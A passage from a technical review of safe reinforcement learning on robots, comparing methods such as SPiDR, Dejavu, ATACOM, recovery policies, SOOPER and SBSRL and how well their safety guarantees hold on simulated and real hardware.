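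A single score that subtracts a penalty for each violation can fail to reflect a near miss. Suppose the target lies 2 cm inside the safety boundary. Simulation predicts that a shot will stop 6 cm inside it, with an uncertainty of 2.5 cm, and real shots vary by another 2.5 cm. With a confidence factor of 2, the pessimistic prediction is 1 cm inside the boundary, so the arm is allowed to try the shot.

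The puck stops 0.5 cm inside the boundary and 1.5 cm from the target. Because the shot lands close to the target and breaks no limit, a combined score would rate it highly and make the search more likely to repeat it. A separate safety model would average the reading with the simulated prediction, which gives 3.25 cm inside the boundary with an uncertainty of 1.8 cm. The pessimistic prediction is now 0.3 cm beyond the boundary, so the method excludes the shot, which would have had a 14% risk of a violation if repeated.

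Separate models of reward and safety also let the learner treat their uncertainties differently. It can favor shots with uncertain reward, because they might turn out better than expected, and avoid shots with uncertain safety. A combined score has only one uncertainty, which can't be used to do both.

SafeAPT's results support learning safety from real trials, since violations rose from zero to 4.4 per run when the safety predictions stayed fixed. But measuring safety separately from performance is not enough without a safety limit. The multi-objective version of IT&E also treated speed and contact force separately, and most of its trials were still unsafe.

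### SPiDR: safety on the first real trial

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tried to make a controller safe before it had any real-world training. It built on domain randomization, a common technique that trains a controller in many simulators with different masses, friction or motor strengths. However, the average cost across those simulators can be lower than the cost on the real robot.

SPiDR adds a penalty where the simulators disagree. At each step, $n$ of them predict the next state from the same state $s$ and action $a$, and the training cost becomes

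$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j\mathrm{Var}\left(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\right),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of simulator $i$'s prediction. Disagreement grows when a robot is about to stumble, for example, because small physical differences then lead to very different outcomes. The controller learns to avoid such situations.

As and colleagues proved that the expected real cost stays within its limit if the penalty is large enough to cover the simulators' error. That error isn't known in advance, so the method uses disagreement among the simulators to estimate it, which misses any error they all share. The method can still tolerate some shared errors. In one simulated test, every training model of a race car left out the tyre forces present in the test model, and SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit.

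They then tested each controller in five trials on a real race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car's cost covered collisions and leaving the arena, and the Go1's covered joints that moved too close to their limits. Domain randomization met the cost limits in simulation but exceeded them on both real robots, while SPiDR met them on both. RAMU, another method for coping with simulator errors, completed only 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR never fell. However, RAMU trained without domain randomization, which may explain much of the difference.

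Choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ still requires trials on the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. They describe this as improving performance while keeping the robot safe, but each lower value produces a new controller with a smaller safety margin. The proof also covers only the average cost, not the cost of each trial.

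### Approving a controller before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee belongs to the training procedure and depends on its assumptions about the simulators. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new controller on data from an old one that is already known to be safe. It multiplies the cost at step $t$ by

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

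which compares how likely the two controllers were to take the recorded actions. If the new controller would take an action twice as often, the resulting cost counts double. The average of the weighted costs estimates the new controller's cost without running it. Dejavu approves the controller only if an upper confidence bound on that cost is within the limit.

A poor simulator then delays approval but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The experiments allowed a 10% chance of ever deploying a controller with an excessive expected cost, however many updates were made. Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed within the limits on three simulated benchmarks, and Dejavu earned more reward.

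Dejavu's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. On two of the benchmarks, it had a budget of 10 million steps in the environment that stood in for reality, which would take a robot about 56 hours at 50 steps a second. The old controller also has to vary its actions enough to provide evidence about the new one. Tangri and Calliess have not tested the method on a physical robot.

### Fine-tuning after transfer

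A controller that works well in simulation can get worse when it is trained further on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm, a Unitree Go1 and a race car. Each controller had a critic, a network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. A critic trained in simulation can overrate actions on the real robot. The controller then takes those actions more often and reaches states that the critic's training covered even less, which As and colleagues call a "downward spiral".

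They stabilized learning by keeping earlier data, or by collecting some real data before the first update. They also updated the controller only once for every 20 updates of the critic, and in smaller steps. The Franka arm then learned to grasp a cube almost perfectly in about ten minutes. The paper plots the reward of the training episodes but does not report how many unsafe events occurred. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

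In other recent work, practice on the real robot recovered performance lost in the move from simulation. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes and revises a humanoid's control code. One controller's success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 20% on the real robot, then returned to 90% after four rounds of revision based on real trials. The simulator didn't reproduce one of the faults, a hand that stopped short of its target, so more simulated practice would not have fixed it. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned another humanoid whose controller had failed on first transfer. The fine-tuning needed only minutes of real data, but it took several hours and required frequent battery changes.

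Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, did count failures during fine-tuning. They froze the simulated controller of a four-legged Unitree Go2 and trained only a small correction to it, with a recovery controller that took over when the robot tilted too far. They report these average numbers of failures per training run:

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the whole controller | 14.25 | 69 |
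| Retraining the whole controller, with recovery | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction, with recovery | 0 | 2 |

The text gives 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping with recovery, and also describes the new method as free of failures. The paper doesn't make clear whether these failures happened on the real robot or in a second simulator standing in for it. On the real Go2, an hour of jumping practice raised the average reward from −19 to −7 with the small correction. When the whole controller was retrained, the reward levelled off near −15.

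Daneshmand and colleagues had to define the safe region for the recovery controller by hand. When they tried to learn it purely in simulation, its boundaries often did not match the real robot's.

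## Correcting or replacing unsafe actions before the robot carries them out

Safe CMA-ES moves a risky sample into a safe region once, before the rollout starts. A safety layer works during the rollout, checking proposed actions many times a second. The learner may propose any action, and if the action is unsafe, the layer either changes it to a similar safe one or hands control to a recovery policy, a separate controller that steadies the robot.

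A safety layer has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. A wheeled robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. If its safety layer checks 50 times a second but predicts only one step ahead, the robot can keep driving until a wall is 4 cm away, which is too late for any action to prevent a collision.

### When the quadruped's recovery policy takes over

At Google, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, gave four-legged robots a recovery policy. They defined a "safety trigger set" of states in which the robot is close to falling but can still save itself. Control then switches as follows:

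1. Outside the trigger set, the learner controls the robot.
2. When the robot enters the set, the recovery policy takes over.
3. At each later step, a simplified physical model predicts where the learner would take the robot over the next few steps. The learner gets control back only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger set.

For a simulated 24 kg Laikago robot, the recovery policy took over if the body was lower than 0.40 m or higher than 0.55 m, tilted by more than 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolled faster than 0.5 rad/s. Without step 3, the learner would regain control as soon as the robot's tilt fell from 16 degrees to 14, even if the learner's next command would tip the robot over again.

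The learner chooses features of the gait, such as stepping frequency, and a model-based controller computes the motor torques. That controller provides some stability of its own, but the methods Yang and colleagues used for comparison also used it.

### Falls in simulation and on hardware

Across four simulated tasks, the robot fell 48.6% less often on average than with the comparison methods, and its reward was similar or better. It still fell in 2.5% of rollouts when walking with its feet close together (the "catwalk" task), 7.2% when balancing on two legs, and 9.5% when pacing (moving both legs on one side together). Yang and colleagues explain that the recovery policy uses a different gait from pacing, so each switch made the robot wobble.

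They also varied the look-ahead in step 3 and the strictness of the trigger set. The table gives results for the catwalk. Recovery RL is an earlier method that switches when a neural network predicts a high risk of failure.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Look-ahead of 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Look-ahead of 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
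| Look-ahead of 0.16 seconds, strictest trigger set | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Doubling the look-ahead from 0.16 to 0.32 seconds reduced falls by 39% and reward by 9%. The strictest set of triggers, which halved the limits on sideways speed and roll rate, reduced reward by 57% but falls by only 18%. Even that 18% may be due to chance, because the paper gives the spread between runs for the 335 falls as 34 in one place and 234 in another.

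The hardware tests used a 12.7 kg Unitree A1. The abstract reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time. Yang and colleagues' project page shows that this figure comes from two-leg balancing alone and that the robot spent most of the 115 minutes walking back to its starting position. The robot collected training data for 28 minutes. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls, or one for every seven minutes of data collection.

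The A1 never fell while learning an energy-efficient gait (45 minutes of training data) or the catwalk (29 minutes). If the risk of falling was constant, 45 minutes without a fall is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to four falls an hour. The new gait used 34% less energy than the robot's normal trot, and when doing the catwalk the robot placed its feet 41% closer together than usual.

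These results don't test the look-ahead, because the real robot lacked the computing power to run it. Yang and colleagues instead let the recovery policy run for one second each time it was triggered. They also replaced the learned recovery policy with a controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on the real robot. The project page shows a failure with a looser trigger set, in which recovery began too late for the robot to spread its feet.

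### How ATACOM restricts motion

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") changes how the robot responds to the learner's commands instead of switching to another controller. An engineer writes each safety limit as an inequality $k(s)\le 0$, where $s$ is the robot's state. For an arm near a wall, $k$ can be minus the distance from the arm to the wall.

ATACOM then adds a slack variable $\mu$, which measures the room left before the limit:

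$$k(s)+\mu=0 .$$

For the arm, $\mu$ is the gap to the wall. The combinations of position and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The directions that run along the surface at a given point form its tangent space, and ATACOM allows only motions in those directions. The arm can slide parallel to the wall without using any slack, but it can approach the wall only by using up slack at the same rate.

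The layer makes slack harder to use as it runs out. It multiplies changes in slack by

$$\alpha(\mu)=e^{\beta\mu}-1,$$

which falls to zero at the limit. Suppose the learner controls the velocity of the arm's tip, and the layer describes the allowed directions with perpendicular vectors of unit length. The tip then approaches at a fraction $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ of the commanded speed. With $\beta=10$ per metre and a command of 1 m/s, it moves at 0.99 m/s when it is 20 cm from the wall, 0.54 m/s at 5 cm and 0.10 m/s at 1 cm. A smaller $\beta$ slows it sooner.

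One further term compensates for motion that would continue without a command, such as drift, and another pushes the robot back if it has crossed a limit. The calculation needs only simple matrix operations, but it relies on an accurate model of the robot and formulas for the limits.

### Directional constraints

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ATACOM slows learning, especially early in training. ATACOM slows motion away from a limit as much as motion towards it. In the wall example, an arm 1 cm from the wall moves at only 0.10 m/s when commanded to retreat at 1 m/s. It takes about 0.15 seconds to get 5 cm from the wall, instead of 0.04. An untrained learner that gets close to a limit therefore spends longer there.

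Their remedy, ATACOM-DC, checks the direction first. After compensating for drift, it calculates how fast the proposed action $u$ would change each constraint:

$$\dot c_i=J_i(s)\,G(s)\,u .$$

Here $J_i$ describes how constraint $i$ changes with the robot's state, and $G$ describes how the action changes that state. If $\dot c_i$ is negative, the robot is moving away from the limit, and the layer ignores that constraint for this action. The arm can therefore retreat from the limit at full speed but still has to approach it slowly. With a perfect model, the method keeps ATACOM's safety guarantee, because the only motions it stops altering were already safe.

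Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC in simulation on three tasks, with SAC as the learner and 15 runs per method. A Kuka arm had to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal, a simpler three-joint arm had to do the same in a plane, and a quadrotor had to follow a target around an obstacle. They measured safety by adding up how far the robot exceeded the limits in each episode.

In their learning curves, ATACOM-DC learned faster than ATACOM on every task and generally reached better final performance. Violations were close to zero for both versions, and ATACOM-DC's were mostly similar or lower. In the first epochs, however, ATACOM-DC had more violations because it let the untrained learner move more freely. The Kuka arm's faster movements may also have caused small violations because the layer's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

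Without a safety layer, SAC could not learn the Kuka task at all. On the quadrotor and one version of the planar task, its final controller performed better than ATACOM-DC's but still broke the limits.

Another version of ATACOM learns its constraints from data, so it starts with no information about where the danger is. Directional constraints helped it on one version of the planar task but had no clear effect on the other. Magliano and colleagues also tried learning the constraints directly, with a fixed safety margin and without the usual initial period of unrestricted practice. This made learning faster and safer, mainly because the robot spent less time exploring without protection.

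### Switching on bad predictions or simple distances

*Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) first trains a safety policy to bring the robot back to a stable state. Its critic predicts a range of possible outcomes, and the safety policy takes control when the average of the worst 10% looks too dangerous. In simulation, excluding the safety policy's training, no run had more than 27 mistakes on a pole-balancing task or more than 7 with a drone, and some runs had none. On the pole task, the learner reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method without protection. The critic's predictions disagreed widely before a failure, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in those situations.

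*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance rule on real arms. A person records one demonstration that stays clear of obstacles. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from that path, a motion planner generally brings it back. If the arm gets stuck, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These interventions stop permanently once the arm completes an episode with fewer than ten of them.

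The arms learned six tasks, such as inserting a plug and opening a drawer, in 8 to 45 minutes each. Each controller then succeeded in all 50 of its trials with interventions switched off. Liu and colleagues measured success and the number of interventions but not collisions.

### Fitness earned by a different action

With a safety layer, the fitness may come from a different action than the one the learner drew. Suppose an arm may move at up to 1 m/s, the best speed for its task is 0.8 m/s, and the layer reduces any faster proposal to 1 m/s. If the search distribution has a mean of 3 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, all the proposals in a batch of 64 will almost certainly be too fast, so the arm will run every sample at exactly 1 m/s and the violation rate will be zero.

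If the learner records its proposals, samples of 2.2 and 4.1 m/s have the same expected fitness because the robot executes both at 1 m/s. Noise alone determines their ranking, so the mean does not move systematically towards 0.8. If the learner records the executed speeds instead, all 64 are 1 m/s. The cross-entropy method would then fit a Gaussian with a mean of 1 m/s and no spread, and the search would stop without trying 0.8.

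Methods that learn from the probability of each action can go wrong in another way. For a Gaussian, a common update moves the mean in proportion to

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,A,$$

where $a$ is the action, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the proposals, and $A$ is how much better the result was than expected. With the proposed speeds, the fraction averages zero over many samples, so equal results cause no systematic change. With the executed speeds, it is $(1-3)/0.25=-8$ for every sample. A batch that does slightly worse than expected would therefore push the mean above 3 m/s, even further from the best speed.

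Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the loss of information "action aliasing", because many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action. An accurate critic gives all of those proposals the same value, so the learner can't tell which way to adjust its proposals. In their simulated quadrotor example, the learner settled on an unsafe proposal, which the layer corrected to a safe action that wasn't the best one available.

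A common remedy subtracts a penalty for the size of the correction:

$$R'=R-w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\tilde a$ is the executed action and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. With $w=1$, a proposal of 3 m/s loses 4 points and one of 2 m/s loses only 1. The mean then moves down until some samples fall below the limit, where the learner can compare different speeds again. Choosing the weight takes care. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, large weights sharply reduced performance on a pendulum task for some learners. In a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced the performance of one learning method.

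Researchers disagree about whether the learner should record the action it proposed, the action the robot executed, or both. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that PPO and similar methods must store the proposed action, while methods such as SAC, which can learn from other controllers' data, may store either. Yang and colleagues stored the quadruped learner's own action and subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the recovery policy acted. *FAITH* (2026) also updates the learner from its proposals but adds no safety penalty to the reward. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions, trains the critic on the executed one and penalizes proposals that the filter would have to change.

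A recovery policy that takes over completely removes even more information, since its action doesn't depend on the proposed action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) therefore recommends changing gradually from learned to safe behaviour, with less random exploration as the robot approaches a limit.

### A safe record with an unsafe learner

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested how much a learner can come to depend on its safety layer. They used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone, to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. The highest possible return was 250. They trained some controllers without the layer and others with it, using different penalties for corrections, then tested each one with the layer on and off.

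| Training | Training steps over a limit | Return with the layer on | Return with the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer or penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Layer, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Layer, penalty weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Layer, penalty weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Layer, penalty weight 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

The training records of the four learners with a layer look almost equally safe, and none broke a limit in tests with the layer on. An engineer who compared only these violations and the return would choose the weight of 1, but that controller barely worked without the layer. The controllers with heavy penalties kept their return without the layer but still broke limits. Heavier penalties reduced these violations and made the motor commands smoother, which would also help a robot whose gears wear out as Leo's did.

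An experimenter can detect the problem by reporting a correction rate alongside the violation rate:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\tilde a_t\ne a_t].$$

This is the share of the $T$ time steps on which the layer changed the action. In the example with speeds, it is 100%, although the violation rate is zero. The size of each correction also matters, since a proposal of 1.01 m/s is much less worrying than one of 3 m/s.

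Yang and colleagues similarly report how often the recovery policy was in control. As the quadruped learned its energy-efficient gait, the recovery policy's share of time steps dropped from 20% to almost zero. In two-leg balancing, it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The robot's four falls in that task therefore come from training in which the recovery policy was in control most of the time.

Leaving interventions on throughout training can also weaken what the robot learns. When Liu and colleagues did this for the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute this partly to the controller's reliance on outside corrections.

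### The argument for leaving the layer on

A learner that proposes unsafe actions does no harm as long as a safety layer always corrects them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect layer doesn't reduce the best performance a learner can eventually reach. A perfect layer blocks every action that could lead to a state from which the robot might be unable to stay safe, and leaves all other actions unchanged. The proof also requires that training start in safe states and that the same layer stay on when the robot goes into use.

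In their experiments on simulated benchmark tasks, the learners had no violations during training and performed as well as or better than learners without a layer. The theorem doesn't cover learning speed, so it is compatible with the delays that action aliasing causes. It also assumes that the learning algorithm converges, but the search stuck at 3 m/s in the earlier example doesn't converge.

Real layers fall short of this standard. Yang and colleagues tuned the quadruped's trigger set by hand, and the robot still fell. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers for tests on a real Crazyflie in a simulator with randomly varied physics. Despite the layer, 6.3% of training steps broke a limit when the penalty weight was 1. When the layer can fail this often, safety still depends partly on the actions the learner proposes.

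### Contact with people

The quadruped and ATACOM experiments didn't measure contact with people. The quadruped's recovery policy protects the robot by preventing falls, but it places the feet 63% further apart than normal, so a leg could strike someone standing beside it. ATACOM can treat a person as an obstacle, but it then needs to account for the person's movement, because someone reaching towards a robot arm narrows the gap even when the arm is still.

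The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) updated its two main safety standards for industrial robots in 2025. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) covers the whole application and the cell around it, from installation to decommissioning. The distinction matters because the same arm is more dangerous with a sharp tool than with a padded gripper. ISO 10218-1 excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a household robot that learns at home.

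A separate specification, ISO/PAS 5672, describes how to measure the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person. ISO (2023) limits it to professional use in industrial and service settings. Both quantities matter because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons over 10 cm² gives a pressure of 10 newtons per cm², but on a 0.5 cm² edge it gives 200.

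To protect people, limits on force and pressure have to hold for every contact $j$:

$$F_j\le F_{\max}\quad\text{and}\quad p_j\le p_{\max}.$$

Here $F_j$ and $p_j$ are the highest force and pressure during that contact. A limit on the average force would not be enough. In the batch of ten rollouts at the wall, the average was well under the limit despite one hard knock, and the nine gentler rollouts would not have reduced the injury if that knock had hit a person.

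The layer also has little time to react once contact begins. Suppose a moving part with an effective mass $m$ of 10 kg hits a person at speed $v$, and the body at that point behaves like a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the motors add no force, the peak force is

$$F=v\sqrt{mk}.$$

At 0.5 m/s, the contact force peaks at 250 newtons after about 0.03 seconds. A safety layer that checks the motion 50 times a second could correct it only once or twice in that time. To keep the peak force to 150 newtons, for example, the layer would have to slow the arm to 0.3 m/s before it touched anyone.

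## Exploring on hardware with learned models: SOOPER and SBSRL

The quadruped's recovery policy and ATACOM both depend on rules or models that engineers supply. SOOPER and SBSRL, two 2026 methods from ETH Zurich, learn a model of the robot's dynamics while the robot practises, and use the model's uncertainty to decide what the robot may try. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and both methods come with proofs that cover every policy the robot runs during learning, not just the final one. The proofs guarantee a limit on each policy's expected cost, but an individual rollout can still be dangerous.

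### Safety as a cost budget

The usual formal statement of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In each state $s$ the robot takes an action $a$, earns a reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

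where $d$ is the cost budget.

The budget applies to an average. If 99 rollouts cost 0 and one costs 100, the average is 1. A budget of 2 permits this behaviour, although one rollout in a hundred costs 50 times the budget. The budget does limit how common such rollouts can be. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality says that the cost $C$ of a rollout satisfies

$$P(C\ge x)\le \frac{d}{x}.$$

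With a budget of 2, at most 2% of rollouts can cost 100 or more, but up to two thirds can cost 3.

The protection also depends on how the engineer defines the cost. If a rollout has a cost of 1 when it breaks any limit and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the violation rate, and a budget of 0.01 caps that rate at 1%. If the cost grows with the number of unsafe time steps or the energy of a crash, many clean rollouts can offset a few terrible ones and keep the expected cost within the budget.

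Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst rollouts on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. They ran each finished controller 100 times without exploration and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost rollouts. For five standard methods, that average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so their mean cost would have been enough to reveal the problem. The exception was CPO on one task, where the mean cost was 19 but the ten worst rollouts averaged 139. That controller also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best methods.

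Where hazards were dense, stricter penalties made the return collapse before they brought the worst tenth within the budget. On two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the budget and kept their return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works only when a policy can reliably produce rollouts that are both safe and rewarding.

### SOOPER's prior policy and switching rule

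In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the robot a cautious policy, called the prior policy, before it starts to learn. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it must stay within the cost budget under every model of the robot that seems plausible at the start. It can already do the task, but slowly or by a roundabout route. For the transfer tests between simulators, they trained it with SPiDR.

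SOOPER then learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model also gives an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, which shrinks as the robot collects data over $n$ episodes. Before each action, the method adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come:

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later costs count less. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the rollout, including a penalty $\lambda\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ for uncertainty at every step. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy, which in the proof it follows until the end of the rollout.

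Suppose a race car has a budget of 10, and ignore discounting:

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Learner |
| Gap between obstacles, little data | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | Prior policy |
| Same gap, after more episodes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Learner |

The car may enter the gap in later episodes because it has collected data nearby, even though the predicted cost hasn't changed. The quadruped's recovery policy only had to keep the robot from falling and then return control. SOOPER's prior policy completes the task, so a rollout that ends under its control still earns some reward.

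### Learning to do better than the prior

A learner that gets no signal when its actions are corrected can come to depend on the corrections, as the simulated Crazyflie did. SOOPER avoids this by training its policy inside the learned model, where a rollout ends as soon as the switching rule would call the prior policy. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from there. It therefore avoids the switch only when it can safely earn more by itself. In Wendl and colleagues' tests, the robot used its prior less and less as training went on. A version that didn't end rollouts early continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

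Training also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The bonus leads the robot to try behaviours that might earn more reward and to collect the data needed to prove further behaviours safe. Earlier methods often collected these data in a separate phase that ignored reward.

For a chosen failure probability $\delta$, Wendl and colleagues proved that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also proved a bound on regret over $N$ episodes, measured against the best policy that respects the budget:

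$$R(N)\le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much the robot's data could reveal about its dynamics, and it grows with $N$. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would only double the regret bound, so the bound on average regret per episode would halve. Because $\Gamma$ grows, the bound guarantees a shrinking average only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, as it does for some very smooth kinds of dynamics.

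### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main simulated comparison had five tasks, including making a humanoid and a two-legged walker walk, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and driving a race car. Each prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics, and learning continued in one with the right physics. The baselines were SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration method with a backup policy, and two standard CMDP solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which don't guarantee safety during learning. All the baselines started from the same prior policies.

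SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within the budget. In another version of the cart task, where the learner saw only camera images, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the budget throughout, according to Wendl and colleagues' project page.

Wendl and colleagues estimated each recorded cost by averaging over 128 rollouts, so if one rollout had a cost of 100 and the other 127 had zero cost, the recorded cost would be 0.78. Their plots can show that a policy exceeded its expected-cost budget, but not how often individual rollouts exceeded that budget.

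In another test, SOOPER's prior policy helped a simulated robot learn faster as well as stay safe. The robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one it had trained on. With a hand-written backup that braked, it stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than with the prior. Learners that started from scratch failed to find a good policy within 200 episodes, even when they could fall back on the prior or the brake.

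On hardware, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while a computer chose its steering and throttle 60 times a second. Delays in the motors and camera system made the car hard to control. The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed of a crash quadrupled its cost. Leaving the arena also had a cost. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

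Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment, again with five runs, using a prior policy learned from about ten minutes of recorded driving. The average cost again stayed within the budget. On the real car, they compared their method only with the prior policy, so these runs don't show whether SAILR or an ordinary CMDP solver would have crashed more.

### SBSRL checks one policy against many models

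*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces SBSRL, which has no fallback during a rollout. It makes sure that a policy is acceptable before the robot runs it. The word "sampling" in its name refers to sampled models of the dynamics, not sampled behaviours. CMA-ES draws 64 behaviours and runs them all on one robot. SBSRL draws several models of the robot and tests each candidate policy on all of them in computation, and the robot then runs one policy. (The similarly named *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) samples actions.)

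Each sampled model is a complete guess at how the robot responds to any action in any state. The version with a proof works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ models from a Gaussian process before learning starts.
2. After each episode, update the Gaussian process and clip every sampled model so that it stays inside the range that the data still allow.
3. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most $d-\Delta$ under every one of the $M$ models. The margin $\Delta$ covers the difference between the real robot and the closest sampled model.
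4. Also require the policy to pass through states with a minimum total uncertainty, so that the robot learns something from the episode.
5. Run the policy and return to step 2. When no safe policy meets the requirement in step 4, drop that requirement and return the best safe policy.

Suppose the budget is 10, the margin is 1, and five models predict safety costs of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 14 for a policy. The average is 8.4, so a method that checked only the average would run the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the real robot might behave as the fifth model predicts. If later data show that the fifth model overestimated the cost and its prediction falls to 8.5, SBSRL can accept the policy.

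The requirement in step 4 replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus. A bonus needs a weight, and the wrong weight makes the robot explore too much or too little. With a minimum, the robot can pursue reward freely whenever the most rewarding policy would also provide enough new data. The minimum must still be chosen, and in the simulated tests a poor choice slowed learning or lowered the final reward.

The proof shows that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the robot runs has an expected cost within the budget. It also shows that learning stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. As with SafeOpt, this policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only among those that SBSRL can reach from its starting point through other safe policies.

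### SBSRL's results

The first simulations used Gaussian processes and 30 sampled models on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. One baseline, which applied the cost limit only to the average model, exceeded the limit on both tasks. The other was ActSafe, an earlier method by As, Sukhija and colleagues that explores for several episodes before it pursues reward. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, came close to the best possible reward and learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe.

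An additional test compared three ways of drawing the models. Unlike the SOOPER experiments, it recorded the worst of five test rollouts as well as their average. With two of the methods, no rollout exceeded the budget in any of five training runs. The third method redrew its models after every episode, and on the cart task its worst excess averaged 0.025 over the five runs, against a budget of 1.5. The reported spread matches what one run with an excess of about 0.13 and four runs with none would produce. The test provides direct evidence about single rollouts, but only for two simple simulated systems. The main experiments used one of the two methods that stayed within budget, but that method draws fresh randomness at every time step and the proof doesn't cover it.

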